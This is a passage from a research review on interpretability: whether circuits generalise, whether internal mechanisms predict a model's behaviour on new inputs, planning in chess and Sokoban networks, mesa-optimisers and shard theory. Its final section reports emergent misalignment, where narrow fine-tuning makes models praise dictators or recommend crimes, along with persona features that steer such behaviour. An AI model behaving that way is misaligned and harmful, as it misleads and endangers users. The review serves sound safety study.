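The same problem can affect closely studied circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research showing that GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences with the right name fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. *Certified Circuits* gives an example from image recognition, where a circuit found using photographs of crocodiles on land may work badly for crocodiles in water or in cartoons.

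Standard methods for finding circuits make this hard to notice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that they return one circuit per dataset, which assumes that the model processes every example the same way. If it doesn't, the methods can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. The paper proposes first grouping the examples by how much each connection contributes to the model's output on them, then finding a circuit for each group.

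Grouping examples by how much each of the model's connections contributes should give researchers a better description of the examples they have. To apply that description to a new example, they need to know which group it belongs to, and measuring the connections' contributions requires running the model on it. To predict the model's behavior before running it, they would need a rule that assigns an input to a group from the input alone, for instance by checking whether the first number has more digits than the second.

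### Does generalisation require exactness?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, defend a much stronger version of the idea that only an invariant mechanism can be relied on outside familiar inputs. They claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it uses a representation that is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process for every admissible input. A calculator that squares numbers meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a network fitted to examples of $x^2$ does not, however small its error on those examples.

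Their claim is about whether a model answers new inputs correctly, not whether researchers can predict its answers. But it also affects explanations, because if a model only approximates a rule, researchers can't safely use that rule to predict its answers outside the training range.

The argument's main example is a network of ReLU neurons, whose output is made of straight pieces. After training on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, the network roughly follows the line $6x - 9$ for larger $x$. At $x = 6$, the line gives 27, while the correct value is 36. The function $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces, so the same kind of network can learn it exactly. If the training range includes the corner at 0, the network also predicts $|x|$ outside that range with essentially no error.

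A network that can represent the right function may not learn it. A ReLU network could represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but if its training data include only three, they don't determine where the other teeth are.

Rocha and colleagues say their criterion is not a theorem and describe results that would refute it. One is a network that uses a fitted approximation but still agrees exactly with a process it can't represent, even on new inputs chosen to expose its errors. High accuracy on an ordinary test would not count. Requiring exact agreement comes close to making the criterion true by definition, because a network that approximates a process can hardly match it exactly. Their other proposed tests are less circular. For example, they would give up the criterion if more data or larger models kept improving performance outside the training distribution at a rate that didn't shrink towards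 zero.

Many tasks don't require exact computation. On a circle with a period of 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so an angle can be wrong by almost 18° and still be closest to the right digit. A network with small errors can therefore answer correctly over a large range of inputs. Rocha and colleagues would still call it inexact under their definition, because rounding the output doesn't change the approximate calculation behind it. But predicting the answer requires knowing only that the error stays below 18°.

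Small errors matter more when a model carries out many steps. If each step doubles the error it receives and adds up to 0.0001, the total error can reach about 105 after 20 steps. A model that writes down a digit after each step avoids some of this growth, because writing rounds off small errors. But if an error is large enough to change the digit, the next step uses the wrong digit.

We can also infer little about language models from the example of $x^2$. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about growing errors to networks that can output numbers of any size and have no normalisation, the rescaling of activations that transformers use. They cite experiments on eight datasets in which networks with many input variables tended towards a constant output as the inputs became less familiar. They correctly regard this as another failure to compute the right function, but researchers could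 foresee it.

### A sum of small units that internals predict better than behaviour

*Exactness at Inference* also gives good evidence against step 4 of the sceptical argument. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 64 GELU neurons to approximate $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. A GELU neuron, a type common in transformers, outputs almost zero when its input is very negative and almost the input itself when it is very positive. The network's output followed $x^2$ closely within the training range, so someone who knew only its behaviour there would expect it to output about 40,000 at both $x = 200$ and $x = -200$.

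The weights lead to a very different prediction. For large positive $x$, only the 34 neurons with positive input weights contribute much, and their slopes add up to 5.50. For large negative $x$, only the other 30 contribute, and their slopes add up to −5.93. If we ignore the constant terms, these slopes predict outputs of about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,190 at $x = -200$. The network's actual outputs were 1,100 and 1,180.

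This network resembles a bag of heuristics in the ways that matter for the argument. Many small units add their outputs in no particular order, different units are active on different inputs, and together they only approximate the right rule. A list of the units still predicted the network's behaviour far outside the training range, where the guess based on observed behaviour was wrong by a factor of more than 30. The list worked there because it came from the weights. Step 3 assumes that researchers can find rules only by watching which ones activate on a sample, but that limit comes from the method rather than from heuristics.

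Rocha and colleagues had to add up the units to get this result, because a single GELU neuron grows in only one direction. Of the 15 networks they trained, 14 contained some neurons that grew to the left and some that grew to the right, so the network's output grew in both directions. In the remaining network, every input weight was positive, and the output levelled off on the left. Someone who knew the signs of the weights could explain both outcomes.

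This would be much harder for a language model. That network had one input variable and one layer, so every neuron's contribution at $x = 200$ was easy to calculate. In a deep network, a later neuron's input depends on all the earlier layers, and predicting the network's behavior from its weights may take as much work as running it.

Another experiment by Rocha and colleagues suggests that a point's distance from the sample is a poor guide to whether an account can predict its value. They took points from a small region and searched for a formula that matched the values of $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ at those points. The search, whose building blocks included the sine function, found the correct formula. Because the function's values repeat, the training data already determined the values at 56.3% of a set of more distant test points. On average, these points were farther from the training data than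 the test points whose values the data did not determine.

Six neural networks trained on the same function had large errors on both kinds of point, and their disagreement greatly understated those errors. The formula was therefore a much better guide to which answers the data supported than distance or disagreement. The same reasoning applies to 137 + 248, which is no different from 37 + 48 for circles with periods up to 100. The distance between the numbers does matter a great deal for the line that represents size.

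### The version of the argument that survives

A bag of heuristics can predict more than behaviour alone. Known rules can apply to untested inputs and combine in new ways, and the GELU network shows that a list of small units can be right where behaviour is misleading.

A narrower version of the argument holds. A list of heuristics supports a prediction about a new input only if it includes the rules that determine the answer, and researchers have some reason to believe it does before they run the model. They also need to know how strongly those rules contribute and whether they interact. A list compiled only from sampled inputs gives no grounds for ruling out further rules that would change the answer.

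A unified algorithm has to meet the same conditions, as the break at 100 in GPT-J shows, but one successful check can extend it to a whole class of inputs. A bag of heuristics may need a separate check for each new range or pattern, so making predictions takes more work as the inputs they have to cover become more varied.

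## Experiments that use internal mechanisms to predict behaviour on new inputs

Researchers who know how a model handles some inputs can check whether the same mechanism is running on a new one. This gives them a reason to expect a correct answer if it is and a mistake if it isn't. Such experiments are relevant to the argument that describing a model's bag of heuristics predicts nothing beyond the behaviour already observed. But most of them predict only whether an answer will be right, which is easier than predicting the answer itself.

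### Checking a known mechanism on a new prompt

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies within a given range. Earlier research had found that a language model does this by checking the lower and upper bounds separately and answering "yes" if the price passes both checks.

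The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the result of each check. They located the lower-bound result in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound result in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether these results still control the answer when they come from a new prompt. Suppose the original prompts give prices in dollars, and the new one uses another currency and asks whether a price of 9.10 is between 3.50 and 8.00. If the mechanism works as usual, the lower-bound check comes out true and the upper-bound check false.

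The researchers then take a dollar prompt that the model has correctly answered "yes", so both checks are true. They replace its upper-bound result with the one from the new prompt, which should change the answer to "no". If the answer stays "yes", the model has probably failed to carry out that check on the new prompt. They repeat the test with many dollar prompts and with the other check. The new prompt's score is the share of runs that produce the expected answer, and a low score predicts a mistake.

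The researchers need a value for each check to know which answer to expect. They can work out these values from the prices in the new prompt, but then they already know the correct answer and could compare it directly with the model's. They can also infer the values from the model's answer. The score then measures whether that answer agrees with the internal checks, which is informative even when nobody knows the correct answer.

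The other method, value probing, requires no transplants. The researchers train a classifier on prompts with known results to predict whether each check is true or false from the directions for that check. On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the more likely value. Activations between the "true" and "false" groups get a low score, which predicts a mistake. Huang and colleagues also expected low scores for activations unlike any in the training set. But linear classifiers usually give higher scores further from the boundary between the groups, so this method may miss some of the most unusual cases.

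### Five tasks with altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks. The model had to judge price ranges, find the name that occurs only once in a sentence, say which country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and follow an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books.

The researchers altered the prompts for each task in two ways that leave the task the same. For example, they added typos to the price questions, replaced American names with those of Chinese poets, and added a fifth option to the MMLU questions that reads "The correct answer is A". The model's accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points. These prompts are out of distribution for the explanation, because the researchers located the mechanism on the unaltered ones. They did not check whether similar prompts occurred in the model's training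 data.

The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt the model answers correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC-ROC measures only the ranking, so anyone using the method would still have to choose a score below which to expect a mistake.

The researchers compared their methods with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, and with linear probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table's confidence column gives the best of four versions for each row, which favours that baseline.

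| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Single name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
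| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten altered settings, and it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable. It reached 0.870 on price questions with typos, where the best confidence score reached 0.777, but only 0.611 on the task with Chinese names.

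Counterfactual simulation had little or no advantage on unaltered prompts. For price ranges, it scored 0.907, while the probe at the last prompt token scored 0.955. Changing the currency sign lowered the probe's score to 0.627 but lowered counterfactual simulation's by only about 0.05. When the name task was reworded, the score of the same kind of probe fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. The probe apparently relied on features that accompany correct answers in the original wording but don't help produce them.

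A further test varied the difficulty of the altered prompts. The researchers asked the model which country a city was in, after two examples that both came from one other country. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam but only 72% with examples from Suriname, and the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739. The version of counterfactual simulation that compares answers instead of tokens scored between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

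The benefit depends on how much of the mechanism the researchers know. For MMLU, they knew only how the model represents the position of the option it will choose, not how it works out the answer to a question on law or algebra. On the unaltered MMLU questions, ordinary confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

A variable can also control the answer but predict mistakes poorly. Some representations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer when transplanted, but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. To predict mistakes, researchers have to monitor the steps that sometimes fail.

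These results are good evidence that a mechanism found on familiar prompts remains informative on altered ones. But researchers still have to run the model on every new prompt and inspect its activations, and counterfactual simulation requires another run for every transplant. The results therefore don't show that researchers can predict the outcome from a description of the mechanism alone.

### The same sums in digits and in words

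Arithmetic allows a similar test, because the same problem can be written in several formats. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from six families on 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each prompt began with one solved example in the same format. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

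To find a circuit for each format, the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of activation patching from gradients and so avoids a separate run for every neuron. They compared each prompt $x$, such as "44 + 22 =", with a version $x'$ in which the signs are reversed, here "44 - 22 =". A neuron's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

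where $a_i$ is its activation and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to $x$ over its answer to $x'$. The researchers scaled $M$ to be 0 on the reversed prompt and 1 on the original. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the addition and 1 on the subtraction, and each extra unit of activation raises $M$ by 0.01, its score is 0.02. They used the model's own answers for $M$, even when these were wrong, because they wanted the neurons that produced the model's actual behaviour.

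The circuit for a format is the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average scores at the last position of the prompt. To compare two circuits, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap with the digit circuit averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages ranked the same way by accuracy. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other. This share is small, but two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

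Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, even the English correlation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.92. Larger or better-trained models might also have both more overlap and higher accuracy without the overlap causing the accuracy.

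De Varda and colleagues avoided this second problem by comparing sums within the same model. For each sum written in words, they added up the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit to measure how much that circuit contributed to the model's answer. The contribution was larger for sums the model got right. In English, the correlation with correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38. They confirmed the pattern by patching the neurons directly. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, patching restored more of the model's original preference on sums it answered correctly.

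When the digit circuit contributed little, the models almost never answered correctly. When it contributed a lot, they were right more often, but the outcome was still uncertain. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary for a correct answer but other parts of the model can still go wrong. However, the Spanish and Italian figures overstate how easy failure is to predict, since always predicting a wrong answer in Italian would be right about 93% of the time for the median model.

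Simpler information from the model's output predicts correctness at least as well as the circuit's contribution. The researchers compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B, using answer entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness the circuit's contribution and answer entropy each accounted for when the researchers analysed them together with three other predictors.

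| Format | Contribution of the digit circuit | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit's contribution remained significant in all three languages, so it contains some information that entropy lacks. It also did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness on digit sums. But the contribution isn't available before the model answers, because calculating $M$ requires the model's answers to both the original and the reversed prompt.

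### Repairing a failed sum with activations from a solved one

Naganna and colleagues asked whether the neurons that do arithmetic in one format could correct mistakes in another. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, all answered with a single number token. For each format, they ranked the neurons in each layer by their effect on correct answers, then kept those near the top of all three lists. The proportion of shared neurons was highest when each list contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

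The researchers then looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. They ran the failed prompt again and replaced the shared neurons' activations at the last token with those from the solved prompt. For example, if Llama3-8B solved 226 − 68 in code but failed on "226 - 68 =", they copied the activations from the code prompt into the run on the symbolic prompt.

With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, these transplants corrected more than 97% of the failed symbolic additions and subtractions, whether the activations came from code or word problems. They corrected 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of failures, while activations from code gave less consistent results and worked less well with longer lists of neurons. Transplanting the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons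 corrected almost none of the failures.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from a different activation state in a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters. But the solved and failed prompts contain the same calculation, so a transplant could succeed simply by carrying the correct answer into the failed run.

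There are good reasons to think that the transplants carry over the answer itself. They covered layers 16 to 31, and linear probes could read the correct answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, so most of the transplanted layers come after the answer has become available. Almost 80% of the labels that the researchers gave to the shared addition neurons in Llama3-8B also describe the result, not the operands. If neurons for "result between 150 and 180" and "result ends in 8" take their activations from a solved prompt, they will support 158 regardless of what the failed run had computed before.

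The original mistake could then have many causes. For example, the attention heads may have delivered the wrong number to the last token, or a different circuit may have produced a wrong answer that the transplant outweighed. The experiment shows that the same late neurons can write the correct answer in all three formats, which is evidence that the formats share output machinery, but it doesn't show that the failed run used this machinery to calculate.

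A transplant from a different calculation would help to separate these possibilities. If the activations come from a prompt whose answer is 340 and the model then answers 340, they carry the answer. Naganna and colleagues include transplants with mismatched operands in their design, but when they discuss the results they compare matched transplants only with random neurons. Researchers would have to record which number the model gives, not just count corrected answers, because a mismatched transplant should rarely produce the right answer under either explanation. They could also restrict the transplant to layers 16 to 18, before the probes can reliably read the answer.

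### How low overlap and a shared core can both be true

The two arithmetic studies seem to disagree largely because they define a circuit differently. De Varda and colleagues found that the circuits for digits and words share few neurons, while Naganna and colleagues found a compact group that works across formats.

| | De Varda and colleagues | Naganna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Digits and number words in three languages | Symbols, word problems and code |
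| Prompts used to find the circuit | Right and wrong answers | Correct answers only |
| Neurons considered | Top 1% of all MLP neurons | Top neurons in each layer from the onset of the calculation |
| Measure of sharing | Overlap between two complete circuits | Neurons that appear in all three lists |

Even a small overlap between circuits can contain an important core of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a circuit with 1% of them has nearly 4,600. At the average overlap for English, the digit and English circuits would share about 1,160 neurons. The core that corrected over 97% of failures came from lists of about 50 neurons in each of 16 layers, so it contained at most about 800. This core would fit inside the overlap, but nobody has checked whether it consists of the shared neurons.

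Wrong answers probably reduce the overlap as well. The circuit for Italian words is an average over all the sums, most of which the typical model gets wrong, so it includes the neurons that produce the wrong numbers. De Varda and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B by choosing sums so that the model answered 80% correctly in every format. The circuit from each format then predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A circuit built only from digit sums the model got wrong hardly predicted correctness on sums written in words.

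The number formats may also matter. With number words, the model must combine several words into one number before it can add, whereas every answer in the other study is a single number token. Both findings are therefore compatible with the model using different mechanisms to read the numbers and a shared group of neurons for the later part of the calculation.

### When different circuits are different mechanisms

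The copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows that the overlap between two circuits can be uninformative. They ran their circuit search three times for each word-frequency group. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same group had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different groups had an overlap of 0.366. Almost all of the difference between circuits would therefore have appeared without any change in word frequency.

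The connections that appeared in only one group's circuit helped with the other groups almost as much as with their own. When the researchers added these connections to the common core in Pythia-1.4b, the improvement on other groups was 97% as large as the improvement on the connections' own group.

A method that always reported one shared mechanism would give the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules. The networks had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised list after another. In six networks where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the method correctly showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

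Some inputs seem to require different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for different versions of four tasks in three models. For each of 136 pairs of versions, the researchers tested whether the circuit from one also explained the model's behaviour on the other.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
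|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs without any transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs with transfer in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two did not work for three. One-way transfer still matters for practical predictions, because a researcher who had studied only sums of two numbers would have missed something the model needs for three.

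Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs with transfer in both directions, 0.55 for pairs with transfer in one direction and 0.45 for pairs with none. Comparing the parts of circuits therefore can't replace testing a circuit on the new inputs.

High faithfulness also doesn't show whether a circuit implements a unified algorithm or a bag of heuristics. In the same study, a single circuit found on a mix of additions and questions about objects in boxes had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on additions alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on additions. The circuit found on the mix mostly combined connections from these two circuits.

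The paper's method for separating such mixtures groups examples by which connections mattered. In all seven pairs without transfer, which were the clearest cases, it put most examples of the two versions into different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while the other study changed features such as the number of objects or the wording of a question. Changes of the second kind plausibly require additional computation more often. But the additions suggest that rewording alone doesn't always require it, since no pair failed in both directions. Five pairs in a single model are weak evidence about arithmetic in general.

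### Predicting the answer as well as its correctness

In some tasks, predicting whether a model will be correct is enough to predict its answer. The price-range task has only two possible answers, so anyone who knows the correct one and expects a mistake also knows which answer the model will give. In arithmetic, if we predict that Llama3-8B will get 226 − 68 wrong, its answer could still be any of hundreds of numbers.

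The methods also differ in when they make their predictions. Researchers can apply value probing to the prompt before the model writes anything, so it gives a real forecast, though they have to run part of the model to get it. Counterfactual simulation and the measure used by de Varda and colleagues come after the model has answered. They may still help find unreliable answers, but someone who only wants to know what the model said could read the output.

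None of these experiments tests whether a list of heuristics or the Clock algorithm predicts particular answers on new inputs. To test this, researchers could work out a model's rules from sums in digits, use them to predict its answers to sums in words, and record the predictions before running the model. For sums in digits, the baseline would be hard to beat, because always predicting the correct sum would match the median model's answer 87% of the time. GPT-J often makes errors of exactly 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark explained these only after observing them, so they don't count as such a test.

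Sums written in Italian words would be a better test. Past behaviour is enough to predict that the median model will get most of them wrong, but its accuracy and answer entropy don't show which wrong number it will give. If researchers could derive even a third of those wrong numbers in advance from the model's internal rules, they would have predicted something that isn't in its record of right and wrong answers.

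## Goals as a single procedure or as many context-bound rules

Knowing a model's goal could help researchers predict far more of its behavior than knowing how it adds, because one goal can guide actions in situations that have little else in common. If a single internal procedure represents an outcome and selects the actions that lead to it, researchers who found that procedure would have some reason to expect the model to pursue the same outcome in new situations. But if the apparent goal results from many rules that each apply only in certain contexts, there may be no single goal to find.

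*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour there fits both "reach doors" and "reach red things". In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two aims lead to different places. The agent might also have neither aim, and might instead have one rule for turning towards red patches at the end of a corridor and another for going through openings. Its path would then depend on which rules the new maze activated.

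### A search with an internal objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour, so a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. They call a trained network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective the mesa-objective. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the network's actions alone.

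They offer a simple model of when training would produce such a network. Let $P$ be the total optimisation that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. The network has to handle $N$ situations that each require a different policy. If it does $x$ bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs, and training needs $f(x)$ bits to make it capable of this, each situation receives

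$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose that $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 50x$. With 10 situations, a network that does no search gets 100 bits per situation, while one that does 10 bits of search gets 60. With 200 situations, the network without search gets 5 bits and the one with search gets 12.5, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues add that training tends to favour procedures with short descriptions. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one complicated maze.

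Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a network may perform well without any search. When developers spend much more computation on training a network than on running it, training can do most of the computation in advance and leave the network with only "highly-tuned heuristics". Training also changes a network in small steps, so it can produce a search procedure only if partial versions of that procedure already improve performance.

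Hubinger and colleagues reply that heuristics become inadequate when tasks are diverse enough. This explains why search would be useful but leaves open whether training can find it. Their model also assumes that no policy helps in more than one situation, which is the worst case for heuristics. By comparison, each of the rules in Llama3-8B applies to thousands of sums. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

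### Values as influences that depend on context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different picture, shard theory, to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. Shards form through reinforcement. For example, when a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

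If networks learn in a similar way, training would strengthen whatever computation preceded a reward, mainly in situations like the one where the reward occurred. An agent could then seem to pursue one goal throughout training because its shards all favoured the same actions in the training situations.

Critics of shard theory ask what observation would prove it wrong, since almost any choice could come from a shard that formed in a person's past. Its defenders reply that its assumptions are testable, and that the theory would fail if the brain didn't learn through reinforcement or if evolution had built in most human values as specialised modules. They concede that the shards themselves are hard to test, because a person's shards should depend heavily on past events that researchers can't reconstruct.

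That difficulty is smaller for networks, because researchers can record everything that happens in training. But they would still need a mathematical definition of a shard to decide which neurons belong to it, and the theory doesn't yet provide one.

Both pictures can also be partly right. A network may have a general procedure for working out consequences, while many context-dependent influences determine which consequences it favours. Evidence that a network works out consequences therefore does not show that it has a single goal.

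### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token, so the researchers could examine one square at a time.

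The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

The researchers tested this with activation patching, using boards with a small change that affected the network but had little effect on the weaker version. In layer 10, they replaced the activations on the square of the player's next move, here h4. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

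One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the later move's destination to the first move's. Setting the connection between these squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections together. A probe also identified the later move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

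The connection links two squares by their roles in a sequence of moves, whichever squares they are. This makes it much more general than the neuron for A4 in Othello-GPT, which works only for a few fixed squares. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without look-ahead, and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does this varies greatly between positions.

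### A winning move that the network doesn't play

The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead tests showed the same patterns on these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Their probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved.

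The later layers increasingly favour safe moves, which protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered layer 13 to give less weight to those threats, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than recover solutions the network had already found. The researchers don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

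The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, provides more direct evidence about goals. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. If the network had chosen the move with the highest estimate, it would have solved nearly all of them.

The search that produces the network's training targets didn't favor the safer moves either. When the researchers ran it on these puzzles, it gave the correct move an average weight of 93.1%. They suggest that the preference for safety works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The network can look ahead and judge positions, but other influences also affect its choice, which resembles the shard picture.

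### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

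Linear probes could predict from the network's activations whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which direction. Other probes could predict whether a box would leave the square, and where it would go. These predictions formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

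To test whether the plans control behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added one probe vector to mark the short route as unused and another to point the player or a box towards the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the researchers added random vectors instead.

| Layer | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
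|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this type builds its plans. Some channels of the network's internal state store future moves, and small blocks of weights called kernels extend the paths from boxes and targets. When a path reaches an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

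Because the network is convolutional, it applies the same kernels at every square. Each kernel handles only a small part of the task, like a carry detector in column addition, but together the kernels perform a search that works across the whole board.

This is good evidence for a general planning procedure but weaker evidence for a represented goal. Bush and colleagues changed the route the network took to solve a level, not the outcome it was planning for. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on them. Hubinger and colleagues also require an objective represented inside the system. To test for one, researchers could edit a single representation to try to make the network push boxes onto a different kind of square, then check whether its plans change to match on levels they haven't used before.

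### Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Language models can acquire broad dispositions from narrow training. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model may praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If one internal change causes all the harmful behaviour, researchers who find that change might be able to predict harm in contexts they haven't tested.

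*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies the internal feature that most effectively steered an ordinary model towards misaligned behaviour. The paper calls it a "toxic persona" feature because, in training text, quotations from morally questionable characters activate it most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced harmful answers in up to 62% of cases, and steering in the opposite direction almost restored misaligned models to normal behaviour.

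In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four subjects. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random ones.

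When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced harmful answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

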